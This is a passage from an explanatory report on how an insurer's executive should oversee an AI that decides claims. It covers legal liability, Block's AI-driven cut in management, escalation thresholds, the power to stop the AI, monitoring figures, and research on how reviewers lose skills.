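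The law on the 95,000 unescalated claims depends on the country. In the EU, the insurer would need one of the three exceptions and would probably argue that automation is necessary to carry out its contracts. The EU's data protection authorities accept in their guidance that a large volume of cases can sometimes make human involvement impractical, but the insurer would have to consider whether it could use a less intrusive method. Employing 100 reviewers would be expensive but possible, so the argument might fail.

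In the UK, the insurer could let the AI decide and provide the safeguards. The ICO lists denial of insurance among the effects that may be significant. Some small claims might not qualify, but the ICO advises companies to apply the safeguards to every decision unless they can reliably tell which ones matter. The cautious course is to treat all 100,000 decisions as automated, including those that a reviewer signed. It would then not matter whether 7.2 minutes was enough, but the insurer would need enough people to handle appeals. If it refused 10,000 claims a month and customers appealed 11.5% of them, the rate in Medicare Advantage, it would have 1,150 appeals a month. At half an hour each, they would take 575 hours, nearly all the time the five reviewers have.

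### Why "the AI did it" fails as a defence

A promise to a customer is still the company's own when the company leaves the decision to software. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered such a case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. A page on the airline's website ruled out claiming the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

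Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument a "remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that Air Canada could not expect Moffatt to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

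The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned information given carelessly, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a stronger defence. The insurer could not rely on careful testing in the same way, because refusing to pay for a burst pipe that the policy covers is normally a breach of contract, however careful the insurer was. The homeowner would have to prove only that the policy covered the damage, and nothing about the AI.

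Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Most American states adopted a model law on electronic transactions long before modern AI, and it allows automated systems to form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. If the insurer's AI offered a customer a settlement and she accepted, the insurer would therefore find it hard to withdraw the offer on the grounds that no employee had seen it.

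Later rulings suggest that companies that supply AI could also be held responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant who had been rejected more than 100 times sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent and could itself be liable for discrimination. In May 2025 she let him notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The case suggests that the insurer's vendor might share some liability, but the insurer would still be liable to its customers.

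Cases that depend on what a company knew are harder. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading program in Singapore sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, because the program could only follow his rules. This approach works less well for an AI that nobody programmed line by line. If the insurer's AI refused a claim despite having the plumber's report, a court might have to decide whether the insurer "knew" what the report said. The customer would argue that the insurer can't deny having read a file it gave to its AI.

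### The UK's named senior managers

The laws so far mostly make the company pay, but in British finance a regulator can also act against an executive personally. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered insurers since December 2018, each senior manager needs the regulators' approval and has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the company breaks a rule in her area, a regulator can fine or ban her if it proves that she didn't take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. She may delegate work, but she must choose an appropriate person and supervise the delegated work effectively.

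The best example of what this involves predates the current wave of AI. In April 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found he had not made sure that TSB properly assessed whether its main supplier was ready. By analogy, an executive who bought the insurer's AI would need better evidence of its accuracy than the vendor's assurance.

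If her reviewers approved 95% of escalated claims, a regulator would probably want to know when she first saw that number and what she did to check whether the approvals were right. A good answer would be that she planted claims with known errors, audited unescalated claims and asked for more hours when the results were poor. Doing nothing would be hard to defend, because ten planted claims a month would take only about 1% of each reviewer's time. She would not have to show that no wrong decision had harmed a customer.

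The regime does not mention AI, and it is still uncertain how it applies. The Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, has said it will rely on its existing rules instead of writing special ones for AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized this approach and asked the authority to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms customers. No regulator is known to have punished a senior manager for failing to supervise an AI. It is also unclear whether letting an AI decide claims counts as delegation, since the rules describe delegation to a person.

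### Delaware's duty of oversight

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a much narrower duty for directors. It began with *Caremark* (1996), in which shareholders sued the directors of a health care company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors. The court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Delaware's courts later held that directors breach this duty if they make no effort to create such a system or consciously ignore what it reports. Carelessness is not enough, and the *Caremark* court called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

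*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders can sometimes get past the first stage. Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed. Blue Bell's factories had safety procedures and were inspected by regulators, but the court held that this did not amount to board supervision of the company's most important legal risk.

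Paying valid claims is arguably as central to an insurer's business as food safety is to an ice cream maker's. A board that heard every quarter how much the AI had saved, but never how many claims it had wrongly refused, would resemble Blue Bell's. The comparison has limits, because an error rate of 2% is not illegal in itself, and Delaware's courts distinguish breaking the law from ordinary business risk. American insurance law does forbid insurers to refuse claims without a reasonable investigation, but it is untested whether an AI's reading of a file can count as one. State insurance regulators warned in a 2023 model bulletin that decisions made with AI must comply with the same insurance laws as any others, and asked insurers to make senior managers accountable to the board for their AI programmes.

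In January 2023, a Delaware judge extended the duty of oversight to officers, the executives below the board. The case concerned the former head of human resources at McDonald's, whom shareholders accused of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must watch for problems in their own area and report serious ones upward. He dismissed the case that March for other reasons, so nobody had to pay damages.

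Under this rule, a 95% approval rate would not be enough for a lawsuit against the insurer's head of claims. Shareholders would need facts suggesting that she knew of serious legal violations and deliberately did nothing. Suppose she learned from an audit that the AI was misreading a new clause and refusing ten valid claims a day, and she kept the report from the board to protect her bonus. Shareholders could then plausibly accuse her of acting in bad faith. They would be suing on behalf of the company, so any money would go to the insurer, not the customers. No Delaware court is known to have applied the duty to the supervision of an AI.

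The two regimes give executives different incentives to find out how well their reviewers work. In Delaware, an executive who never orders an audit leaves less proof of what she knew, though a board that receives no such information takes a legal risk itself. A British regulator could hold the missing audit against her, because a reasonable person in her position would have ordered one.

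## What is left for the leader to do

The executive who answers for the insurer's AI would once have run a department of about 100 people who decided claims, with perhaps ten team leaders supervising them. Now she has five reviewers, and it isn't obvious what the team leaders would still do or how much of her own job remains.

### What managers did before

In the week after a storm, one of those team leaders might tell the head of claims that roof claims have doubled, and tell her team what he wants done about it. She might also decide that families who can't live in their homes come first, settle a dispute between a colleague and the fraud department over a claim, and sit with a new employee who keeps misreading invoices. If her team makes too many mistakes that month, she has to explain why.

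AI can most easily take over the first of these tasks, passing information up and down the organization. A system connected to the claims database can report the rise in roof claims to everyone within hours. It can also sort the queue, but only after somebody has decided whether an uninhabitable house matters more than a long wait. In a dispute, it can set out the evidence on both sides. That may be enough if the two departments disagree about a date, but not about how suspicious the insurer should be of its customers. An AI can explain an invoice to the new employee, though she may learn less than from a colleague. It can't answer for the results, because nobody can fine it, dismiss it or ban it from the industry.

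There is some evidence that AI reduces coordination work. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), Hoffmann and colleagues studied programmers who maintain open-source software. Those given free access to an AI coding assistant spent more of their effort writing code and less managing projects. But these programmers led volunteers and had no staff to promote or dismiss.

Consultants disagree about what this means for managers. McKinsey's *How agentic AI challenges four rules your organization runs on* describes two predictions. In one, companies need fewer managers because AI does the coordinating. In the other, everyone becomes a manager, overseeing AI agents that do the work. The article leans towards the second, but offers its ideas as points for reflection and reports no test of them. *How AI-Native Companies Are Rebuilding the Management Function* (Meyer, 2026) reports that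 the research firm Gartner made a forecast in late 2024 that one in five organizations would use AI to flatten their structure and remove more than half of their middle management posts by the end of 2026. That forecast now looks too high, because few respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said AI had contributed to a smaller workforce.

### Dorsey and Botha's case against hierarchy

In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, published on March 31, 2026, Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha argue that AI can replace most of what middle managers do. Both men gain if investors believe them. Dorsey runs Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App. Botha sits on Block's board and is a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, which invested early in Block.

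Dorsey and Botha start from the span of control, the number of people one manager directly supervises. The Roman army put eight soldiers under one leader, ten such groups under a centurion, and so on up to a legion of about 5,000. Dorsey and Botha think this structure worked around a human limit, because a leader can manage only three to eight people well. A large organization therefore needs many layers, and each layer slows information down. They argue that Prussian staff officers, American railroads and modern corporations all refined this structure without escaping the trade-off. Later experiments with flat structures also had problems. Spotify returned to more conventional management as it grew, and the shoe retailer Zappos lost many employees after it abolished managers' titles. Dorsey and Botha attribute these problems to removing the hierarchy without another way to pass information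 along.

They say AI can now carry it. Block's employees work remotely, so their discussions, plans, designs and code leave written records. An AI can use these records to build a "world model" of the company, which shows anyone who asks what others are building and what is holding them up. A second model describes customers based on their payments. An "intelligence layer" then combines Block's services for a particular customer, for example by offering a restaurant a short loan before a slow season. If it can't put together what a customer needs because Block lacks the service, the company learns what to build next without a product manager having to guess.

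Three roles remain for people:

| Role | What the person does | What she no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributor | Builds or operates one part of the system | Wait for a manager to supply context |
| Directly responsible individual | Owns a problem and its results, for example for 90 days, and can draw on other teams' resources | Run a permanent department |
| Player-coach | Does the same work as the others and helps them get better at it | Spend the day in status meetings |

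Dorsey and Botha leave people the ethical decisions, new kinds of situation and decisions with very high stakes. They see no need for a permanent middle layer. They admit that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the plan will probably break before they work.

In Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast recorded soon afterwards, the host suggested that the AI makes most of the decisions in this design. Botha and Dorsey both disagreed with the host. Botha said the leaders still choose what the company is trying to maximize, such as growth or profit per employee. Dorsey said AI gives people more context for their decisions, and that ideally customers would make most of the decisions through what they ask for.

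Dorsey also said there were about five people between him and the most distant employee. He wanted two or three by the end of the year, and ideally none, with all 6,000 employees reporting to him. If every manager had the same number of direct reports, five intermediate levels would require about four each. Three levels would require eight or nine, which is barely above the limit that Dorsey and Botha give, and two would require about 18. With no intermediate levels, Dorsey would have 24 seconds a week for each employee if he spent 40 hours a week talking to them. Only the goals of two levels and none depend on AI doing what managers did.

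### What has happened at Block

Block began restructuring before Dorsey made this argument. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 he replaced its separate business units with company-wide departments such as engineering, design and sales. By then the company had let about 1,000 people go that year and capped its staff at 12,000.

On February 26, 2026, Dorsey announced a far larger cut, from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. He told Sequoia the decision took less than three weeks. His team asked how many people Block needed first to keep its services running, then to satisfy its regulators, and then to grow and rebuild the company around AI. They added a margin for mistakes, and he said they made some. He kept the group that discussed the cut very small, although Botha said the plan changed in response to managers and directors.

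Dorsey gave AI as the reason for the job cuts, but Forbes' *Block je trebao biti novi početak za Jacka Dorseyja nakon Twittera* reports another explanation. Block had grown from about 3,800 employees in early 2020 to nearly 13,000 in 2023, and its shares had fallen 70% from their 2021 peak. Nate Svensson, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, thought the company was using AI as an excuse to undo its earlier hiring. Dorsey conceded that Block had hired too many people, and blamed his own decision to run Cash App separately from Square. Both explanations may be partly right, but Block is a poor test of the theory because a company with too many employees can cut some of them without an AI to replace them.

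Many employees were angry. In a poll on Blind, an app where staff post anonymously, 87% of 271 current and departing employees said Dorsey should resign or lose his job. The poll doesn't represent the whole staff, because people who had just been laid off could vote and the angriest had the most reason to vote. At the meeting after the announcement, Dorsey wore a hat with "love" on it, which offended at least one employee, according to Futurism's *Jack Dorsey Defends Wearing "Love" Hat While Firing 4,000 Employees*. He told Wired that he had wanted to handle the layoffs with love and that the severance pay was generous. These accounts give little evidence about whether information now travels better inside Block.

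In August, Dorsey said that Block was shipping products faster with its smaller staff and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). The financial results are better evidence, at least that the cut did not quickly cripple the company. Gross profit in the quarter to September 30 was $3.2 billion, 22% more than a year earlier (Observer, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market*). It had grown by 24% in the last quarter before the layoffs (Munis, 2026, *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*), so the reorganization did not visibly speed growth up or slow it down.

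Aktiencheck's *Block Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that Block's preferred measure of operating profit, which leaves out certain costs, rose by 92%, but operating profit under standard accounting rules rose by only 5%. Much of the growth came from lending. The volume of consumer loans and instalment purchases rose by 40% to $19 billion, and loan losses also rose. If a leaner Block is making worse lending decisions, the effects may not show for many more months.

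In early November, Block announced another round of layoffs in an internal email. Aaj Tak's *ब्लॉक में फिर छंटनी, अमेरिकी कर्मचारियों को मिलेगी $5,000 की मदद*, which relays a Business Insider report, says that Block was also changing some responsibilities and reporting lines, and that the layoffs were likely to affect teams including customer operations and risk operations. The number of jobs cut is not known. Dorsey had told Sequoia that the February cut was partly a way to avoid demoralizing cuts every year. A second round within nine months weakens that argument, though less so if it was small.

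Late in the year, Dorsey repeated his case in an interview with the executive editor of Harvard Business Review. According to Xataka, he called a company a technology for distributing information, tasks and responsibility. He argued that if anyone can look up what others know, a company needs hierarchy much less for communication. He still wanted a person to check that what Block builds fits its values and strategy. When the interviewer raised the layoffs, he admitted that such a change is uncomfortable but said he would accept losing some credibility if the change worked in the long run.

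By then he also had a product to sell, Builderlab, which he presented on November 10. It offers other companies the AI tools that Block uses itself. Observer reports that Block expected its first revenue from "machine intelligence" in the last quarter of 2026. Sales will be a useful test of the tools, but they won't show whether a company can do without middle managers, because buyers can use the software and keep their hierarchies.

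### What hierarchy does besides passing information

Dorsey and Botha's argument depends on the claim that hierarchy exists mainly to move information. In Garicano's economic model, its purpose is instead to bring rare problems to the few people who know how to solve them. Even if an AI gave everyone perfect information about the insurer's queue, the cracked wall would still need an engineer. The hierarchy would lose its purpose only if the AI could also solve the rare problems.

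Their customer signal also works less well outside payments. Dorsey and Botha call money "the most honest signal in the world". At an insurer, a wrongful refusal shows up as a saving, and a homeowner who gives up on a valid claim looks the same in the accounts as one whose claim was never valid. A model that learned from these payments would get no signal that the refusal was a mistake.

Written records leave things out as well. A reviewer may mention to her team leader over lunch that the AI's summaries of plumbers' reports have seemed thin lately, but not put it in a message that the chief executive can search. Dorsey answers that managers filter information too, because of office politics and their own agendas. He has a point. In Robodebt, lawyers had warned in writing, and senior officials still let a misleading proposal reach the cabinet. Searchable records would help people find such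 warnings, but someone still has to write them down and someone else has to act on them.

Managers can also contest a plan. If a team leader's superior wants refusal letters to go out twice as fast, she can reply that her team will stop reading the files. Because she speaks for ten employees, she is harder to ignore than a single reviewer. This safeguard depends on the manager's courage, and layers of managers can delay good plans as well as bad ones, but removing them tends to concentrate power. In *The Flattened Firm* (2012), Julie Wulf examined reporting lines at large American companies over 14 years and interviewed executives. Companies that had removed layers made more decisions at the top, the opposite of what advocates of flat structures promise.

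Research on wide spans predates today's AI, but it concerns tasks that software has not clearly taken over. In *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination, and Flight Departure Performance*, Jody Hoffer Gittell (2001) compared nine sites where airline staff prepared planes for departure. Groups whose supervisors had fewer people under them coordinated and performed better, and those supervisors had time to work alongside their staff and coach them. Nine sites is a small sample, and the sites may have differed in other ways. The supervisors who did best resemble Dorsey's player-coaches, but they could work this way because their spans were narrow, and Dorsey wants wider ones.

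In *The Value of Bosses* (2015), Lazear, Shaw and Stanton used productivity records from a large service company to show that replacing one of the worst 10% of bosses with one of the best 10% raised a team's output by more than adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. They attributed most of the effect to teaching. Their results support having good bosses more than they support having many bosses, and Dorsey could fairly say that his player-coaches do the teaching.

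A leader also has to settle conflicts between employees. Google abolished its engineering managers in 2002, but the experiment lasted only a few months because too many employees went straight to Larry Page, one of the founders, with expense reports and personal conflicts. David Garvin describes this in *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management* (2013). An AI could handle the expense reports today, but it is less likely to be able to settle the personal conflicts.

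A manager's time limits how many people she can supervise. If she gives each direct report half an hour a week, she spends four hours on eight people and 25 hours on 50, the number per manager that Munis reports for Meta's AI team. If she cuts the meetings to five minutes, she will probably hear only what people are ready to say at once, and an employee who suspects a problem but can't prove it may never bring it up.

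The same limit applies to people who manage AI agents. In July 2026 Block released Buzz, a shared workspace in which each agent has its own account, cryptographic keys and permissions, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). Buzz records each action under the agent's own identity, so a company can later find out which agent refunded a customer. This is better than having agents borrow an employee's account. But if one person directs ten agents that each make 100 decisions a day, checking a day's decisions at 7.2 minutes each would take 120 hours. She can only monitor the agents, and the log doesn't show whether she did.

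Short assignments also weaken accountability. Dorsey and Botha's directly responsible individual might own a problem for 90 days. Nick van Terheyden, whose blood test Cigna refused to pay for, waited seven months for an outside reviewer to find the refusal wrong. By then, the owner of such a decision at a company organized like Block could have changed assignments twice. An insurer could still use temporary owners if it recorded who held each role and when, and made them answer for what they did in it.

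### What the AI should aim for, and what it may not settle

Botha remarks that leaders choose what to maximize, and this is the first decision that the insurer's executive can't leave to the AI. Suppose 1,000 claims of $2,000 each are so unclear that each has a 40% chance of being covered. If a wrongful refusal counts as much as a wrongful payment, the AI should refuse them all, and 400 customers will lose money they were owed. If a wrongful refusal counts twice as much, the AI should pay any claim that is more than one-third likely to be covered. It will therefore pay all 1,000, and 600 customers will get money they were not owed. The AI can estimate the 40%, but the executive has to judge how much worse it is to wrong a customer than to overpay one, because that depends on how the insurer wants to treat people.

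If nobody makes that judgement, the AI will still follow some rule, which may be the vendor's default setting or a pattern learned from old records. If earlier staff refused unclear claims to save money, the AI will have learned to do the same. Managers also tend to fall back on what is easy to count, as Cigna did when it tracked how many cases its doctors cleared. Such examples show that a badly chosen measure can do harm, but not which measure is right.

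She must also decide which claims the AI may never settle alone. Dorsey and Botha's list of ethical, new and high-stakes cases is sensible advice, and GitLab's is similar, but neither is a rule that software can apply. "New" is the hardest to define, because an AI that misreads an unfamiliar clause may still report high confidence. The insurer could define it by date and send the first 200 claims under any new policy wording to a person, which would cost $2,400 at $12 each. If the AI misread the burst-pipe clause, reviewers would see the same strange refusal repeatedly within days, before the AI had wronged hundreds of customers.

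Without such a list, the AI settles every claim on which its confidence is high, including refusals that leave a family without heating. A list that is too long also does harm, because reviewers change some right decisions to wrong ones. The executive should add a type of claim only if the law requires a person to handle it, or if a trial shows that her reviewers handle it better than the AI. Nobody has tested the rule about the first 200 claims, and the right number would depend on how varied the claims are.

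### The threshold and the number of reviewers

The formula given earlier put the insurer's escalation threshold at an 8.6% chance of error. The mathematics is well established and an analyst can do the calculation, but the executive has to supply the cost of a wrong decision and make sure that someone measures how well the insurer's reviewers do. The result is meaningless without that measurement. If nobody is responsible for the threshold, it will probably stay where the vendor set it or change for the wrong reasons. A manager with an overflowing queue can clear the backlog within a week by raising the threshold to 15%, and his report will look excellent even though the AI is now settling claims that deserved a review.

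The leader should use the same measurements to decide how many reviewers to employ. One more reviewer costs the insurer $12,000 a month and adds 120 hours, enough to review 1,000 more claims at the usual pace. If 10% of those were wrong, she would correct 60 errors and create 45, a gain worth $30,000. If only 8% were wrong, she would correct 48 and create 46, and the $4,000 gain would not cover her pay.

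Alternatively, the insurer could keep the queue at 5,000 claims and use the new reviewer's hours to raise the time per claim from 7.2 to about 8.6 minutes. This pays for itself if the whole team prevents six more of the 1,000 wrong decisions in the queue each month. The executive should probably try this first, since even a small improvement would cover the cost, and measure the result for a few months before making the post permanent.

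Unless someone decides how many reviewers the insurer needs, the number will depend on the budget. Cutting a reviewer produces a saving in next month's accounts, but the errors missed as a result only show up if someone audits the decisions. Block's three questions about staffing, as Dorsey described them, did not include how many mistakes the remaining people would catch, although the question about regulators may have covered part of it. An insurer that used those questions to size its review team could meet every legal requirement without knowing whether its reviewers were catching mistakes.

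### Who may stop the AI

The insurer also needs the named owner described earlier, who can halt the AI without asking permission. The insurer can easily give her that power, but she would struggle to use it, because the AI decides about 3,300 claims a day and the five reviewers can read about 250. If she switched the AI off entirely, over 3,000 customers a day would join a queue that nobody could clear, and she would be under pressure to switch it back on by the afternoon.

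The executive should therefore decide in advance how much the owner can stop. Holding back refusals under one clause might give reviewers a few dozen more claims a day. If the AI refuses 10,000 claims a month, holding back all refusals while payments continue would give them about 330 more a day. That would more than double their work, so the insurer would need a list of former claims staff or contractors it could call in. Only a fault that also affected payments would justify a complete stop.

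If nobody decides in advance who is allowed to act on a fault, the first person to notice one has to find out while the AI keeps refusing claims. McKinsey's general advice is that vague decision rights become a liability once AI can act without waiting for permission. The insurer can test its own decision rights cheaply by stopping one type of refusal on an ordinary working day and seeing how long the stop takes, who objects, and whether the backlog clears.

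### What the leader reads each month

Dorsey would like his directors to question the company's AI directly instead of reading slides. For many purposes this would be an improvement, since they could ask what the slides leave out. But the insurer's AI can't report the errors it doesn't know it has made. The executive needs some figures that people have produced independently of it, and she should see them before anyone, human or AI, has summarized them:

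| Figure | This month at the insurer | What should worry her |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among unescalated claims, from the random audit | About 1,000 | A rise that lasts several months |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers correct | 60% | A fall towards 20%, where review stops helping |
| Share of right decisions that reviewers spoil | 5% | Any rise, since the queue holds four right decisions for every wrong one |
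| Refusal rates by customer group | Twice as high for older customers' storm claims | A gap that the policy wording can't explain |
| Average time per reviewed claim | 7.2 minutes | A fall while the number of claims grows |

She also has to know how uncertain these figures are. If an audit of 1,000 claims finds ten errors one month and 14 the next, the difference is probably due to chance. If she demanded an explanation every time, her staff would learn to invent one. Pooling three months of audits would narrow the estimate of unseen errors to between about 650 and 1,350, without any extra audits. But a sudden cluster of errors under one clause deserves immediate attention, however small the sample.

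An executive who never chooses which figures she sees will get those that are easiest to produce, such as the number of claims settled, the average time to payment and the wages saved. All of these would improve if the AI refused every burst-pipe claim within a second. Better figures come from random sampling, which is standard statistics, and from planted errors, which have worked in some experiments. There is much less evidence on whether executives act on the figures they read. Uber's self-driving unit, for example, rarely watched the videos it made of its operators.

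## What changes when employees ask the AI instead of each other

An executive's monthly figures cover only what someone has decided to count. She hears about other problems only if employees talk to each other and to her, and employees who ask an AI instead may talk to each other less. They may also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge, and teach less of it to their successors.

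### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic (2025), which studied how its own engineers and researchers use Claude by surveying 132 of them in August 2025 and interviewing 53. Employees commonly reported going to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee asked far more questions than before but took 80% to 90% of them to Claude. Another relied on the team 80% less but called the remaining 20% crucial.

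About half said their teams worked together as before. Others had less contact with colleagues, and several said that Claude now gave junior staff much of the coaching that senior engineers used to give. One senior engineer was sad to get fewer questions from junior colleagues, but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

The respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* work for the company that sells Claude, and they did not answer anonymously, since the first item asks for their name. About half of them responded to a post in the company's chat channels. Researchers contacted another 207 people directly, and fewer than a third replied. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond, so people with strong opinions about Claude were probably overrepresented. Employees who wanted to please their managers would have exaggerated Claude's benefits, so the complaints about losing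 contact with colleagues are more believable than the reports of higher productivity. Anthropic has since replaced the models the employees were using with more capable ones, so its staff may ask each other even fewer questions today.

An experiment outside Anthropic had a similar result. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, had 248 knowledge workers read descriptions of work tasks and rate how willing they would be to ask a colleague for help. They were less willing when the task involved using AI, especially for brainstorming. The drop was smaller if they used the AI in a workspace that colleagues could see. Relationships among ordinary staff suffered more than those of managers. The participants were predicting their behaviour in imagined situations, so the experiment can't measure how many real conversations disappear.

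Employees probably ask the AI because asking a colleague takes up the colleague's time and may make them look incompetent, while an AI is always available and they can ask it a basic question without embarrassing themselves in front of a coworker. Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* cites a survey by Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, in which 64% of the workers who said AI made them more productive also said they got on better with it than with their coworkers. That percentage excludes workers who didn't say AI had made them more productive.

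### Skills that reviewers stop using

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about factories and cockpits where human operators supervised automatic controls instead of doing the work themselves, and had to take over when the controls failed. A failure usually requires unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than normal to handle it. But skills fade without use, and people are slow to recall knowledge they rarely need.

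Bainbridge did not think classroom teaching could solve this, because operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. The automated plants of her day still had supervisors who had once run them by hand, but she doubted that later generations would have the same skills. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, since their operators would almost never get to practise.

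The insurer's reviewers have a similar problem. A reviewer who used to decide 30 ordinary claims a day knew roughly what a plumber charges for a burst pipe, so an invoice for three times as much stood out. Now she sees only the claims that the AI or a fixed rule sends her, and a fifth of the proposed decisions are wrong. She may gradually lose her sense of what an ordinary claim looks like.

Anthropic calls its engineers' version of this problem the "paradox of supervision". They need coding skills to supervise Claude, but may lose those skills by relying on it. One security engineer recognized a proposal from Claude as clever but dangerous, the kind of thing a talented beginner might suggest, and said it took experience to see this. Another engineer admitted that their own skills were fading but expected them to come back if needed. A reviewer who has 7.2 minutes to judge a claim doesn't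 have the weeks a programmer may have to relearn something.

The skills most at risk may be the ones reviewers need. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. Their hand-flying had mostly held up, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. The sample is small, but the result is relevant to people who review claims because their work is almost entirely thinking.

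Expertise still matters when people work with newer AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent and found that the more a user knew about the field, the more work the agent did per instruction. Employees who stop building that knowledge may therefore become worse at directing the AI as well as at checking it.

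### The Polish colonoscopy study and its critics

The best-known evidence that routine AI use weakens experts comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. The AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

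The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction of AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their rate before it was introduced.

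Something other than the AI may have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues note that the clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

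A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI:

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
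| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection rate with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later detection rate without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Did the doctors still use AI for other patients? | Yes | No | No |

Pedersen and colleagues think the last row may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, and may have got used to waiting for its markings. If so, the effect could wear off once the AI is gone. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did better with AI, but their later rate did not differ significantly from their first once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

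The insurer never takes its AI away, so its reviewers are closer to the position of the Polish doctors. If the share of errors they correct fell by the same proportion, from 60% to about 47%, the net gain from review would drop from 400 errors a month to about 270. This is only an illustration, because spotting a polyp is very different from reading a policy. Neither study tested whether doctors could still recognize the AI's mistakes. The evidence is also thin, since the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of fading clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one.

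Losing a skill is not always harmful. In a published reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who leave part of the searching to an AI can pay more attention to other tasks, such as inspecting the whole bowel and deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe if a hospital fails to preserve the skills its doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. At the insurer, a reviewer could lose the ability to add up invoices without harm, but she still has to recognize when the AI has misread a policy.

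### Who will replace the reviewers

When the insurer had 100 people deciding claims, it could promote the best of them to difficult cases. If one of its five reviewers now leaves each year, each replacement may never have decided an ordinary claim.

Something similar has happened in surgery. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane described how trainees learn traditional operations by helping the surgeon, who needs an extra pair of hands. A surgical robot lets the surgeon work almost alone, and most of the trainees he studied spent much of their time watching. The few who became skilled learned partly by practising on simulators and by operating with less supervision than the rules required.

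*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites several economic models in which automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors learn skills that nobody has written down. A company may also have little reason to pay for training beginners on its own, because a competitor can hire them once they are useful. If every insurer waits for the others to train people, all of them will eventually run short of reviewers.

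Companies seem to be hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can do. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) found that junior employment fell at companies that adopted generative AI compared with those that did not, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people.

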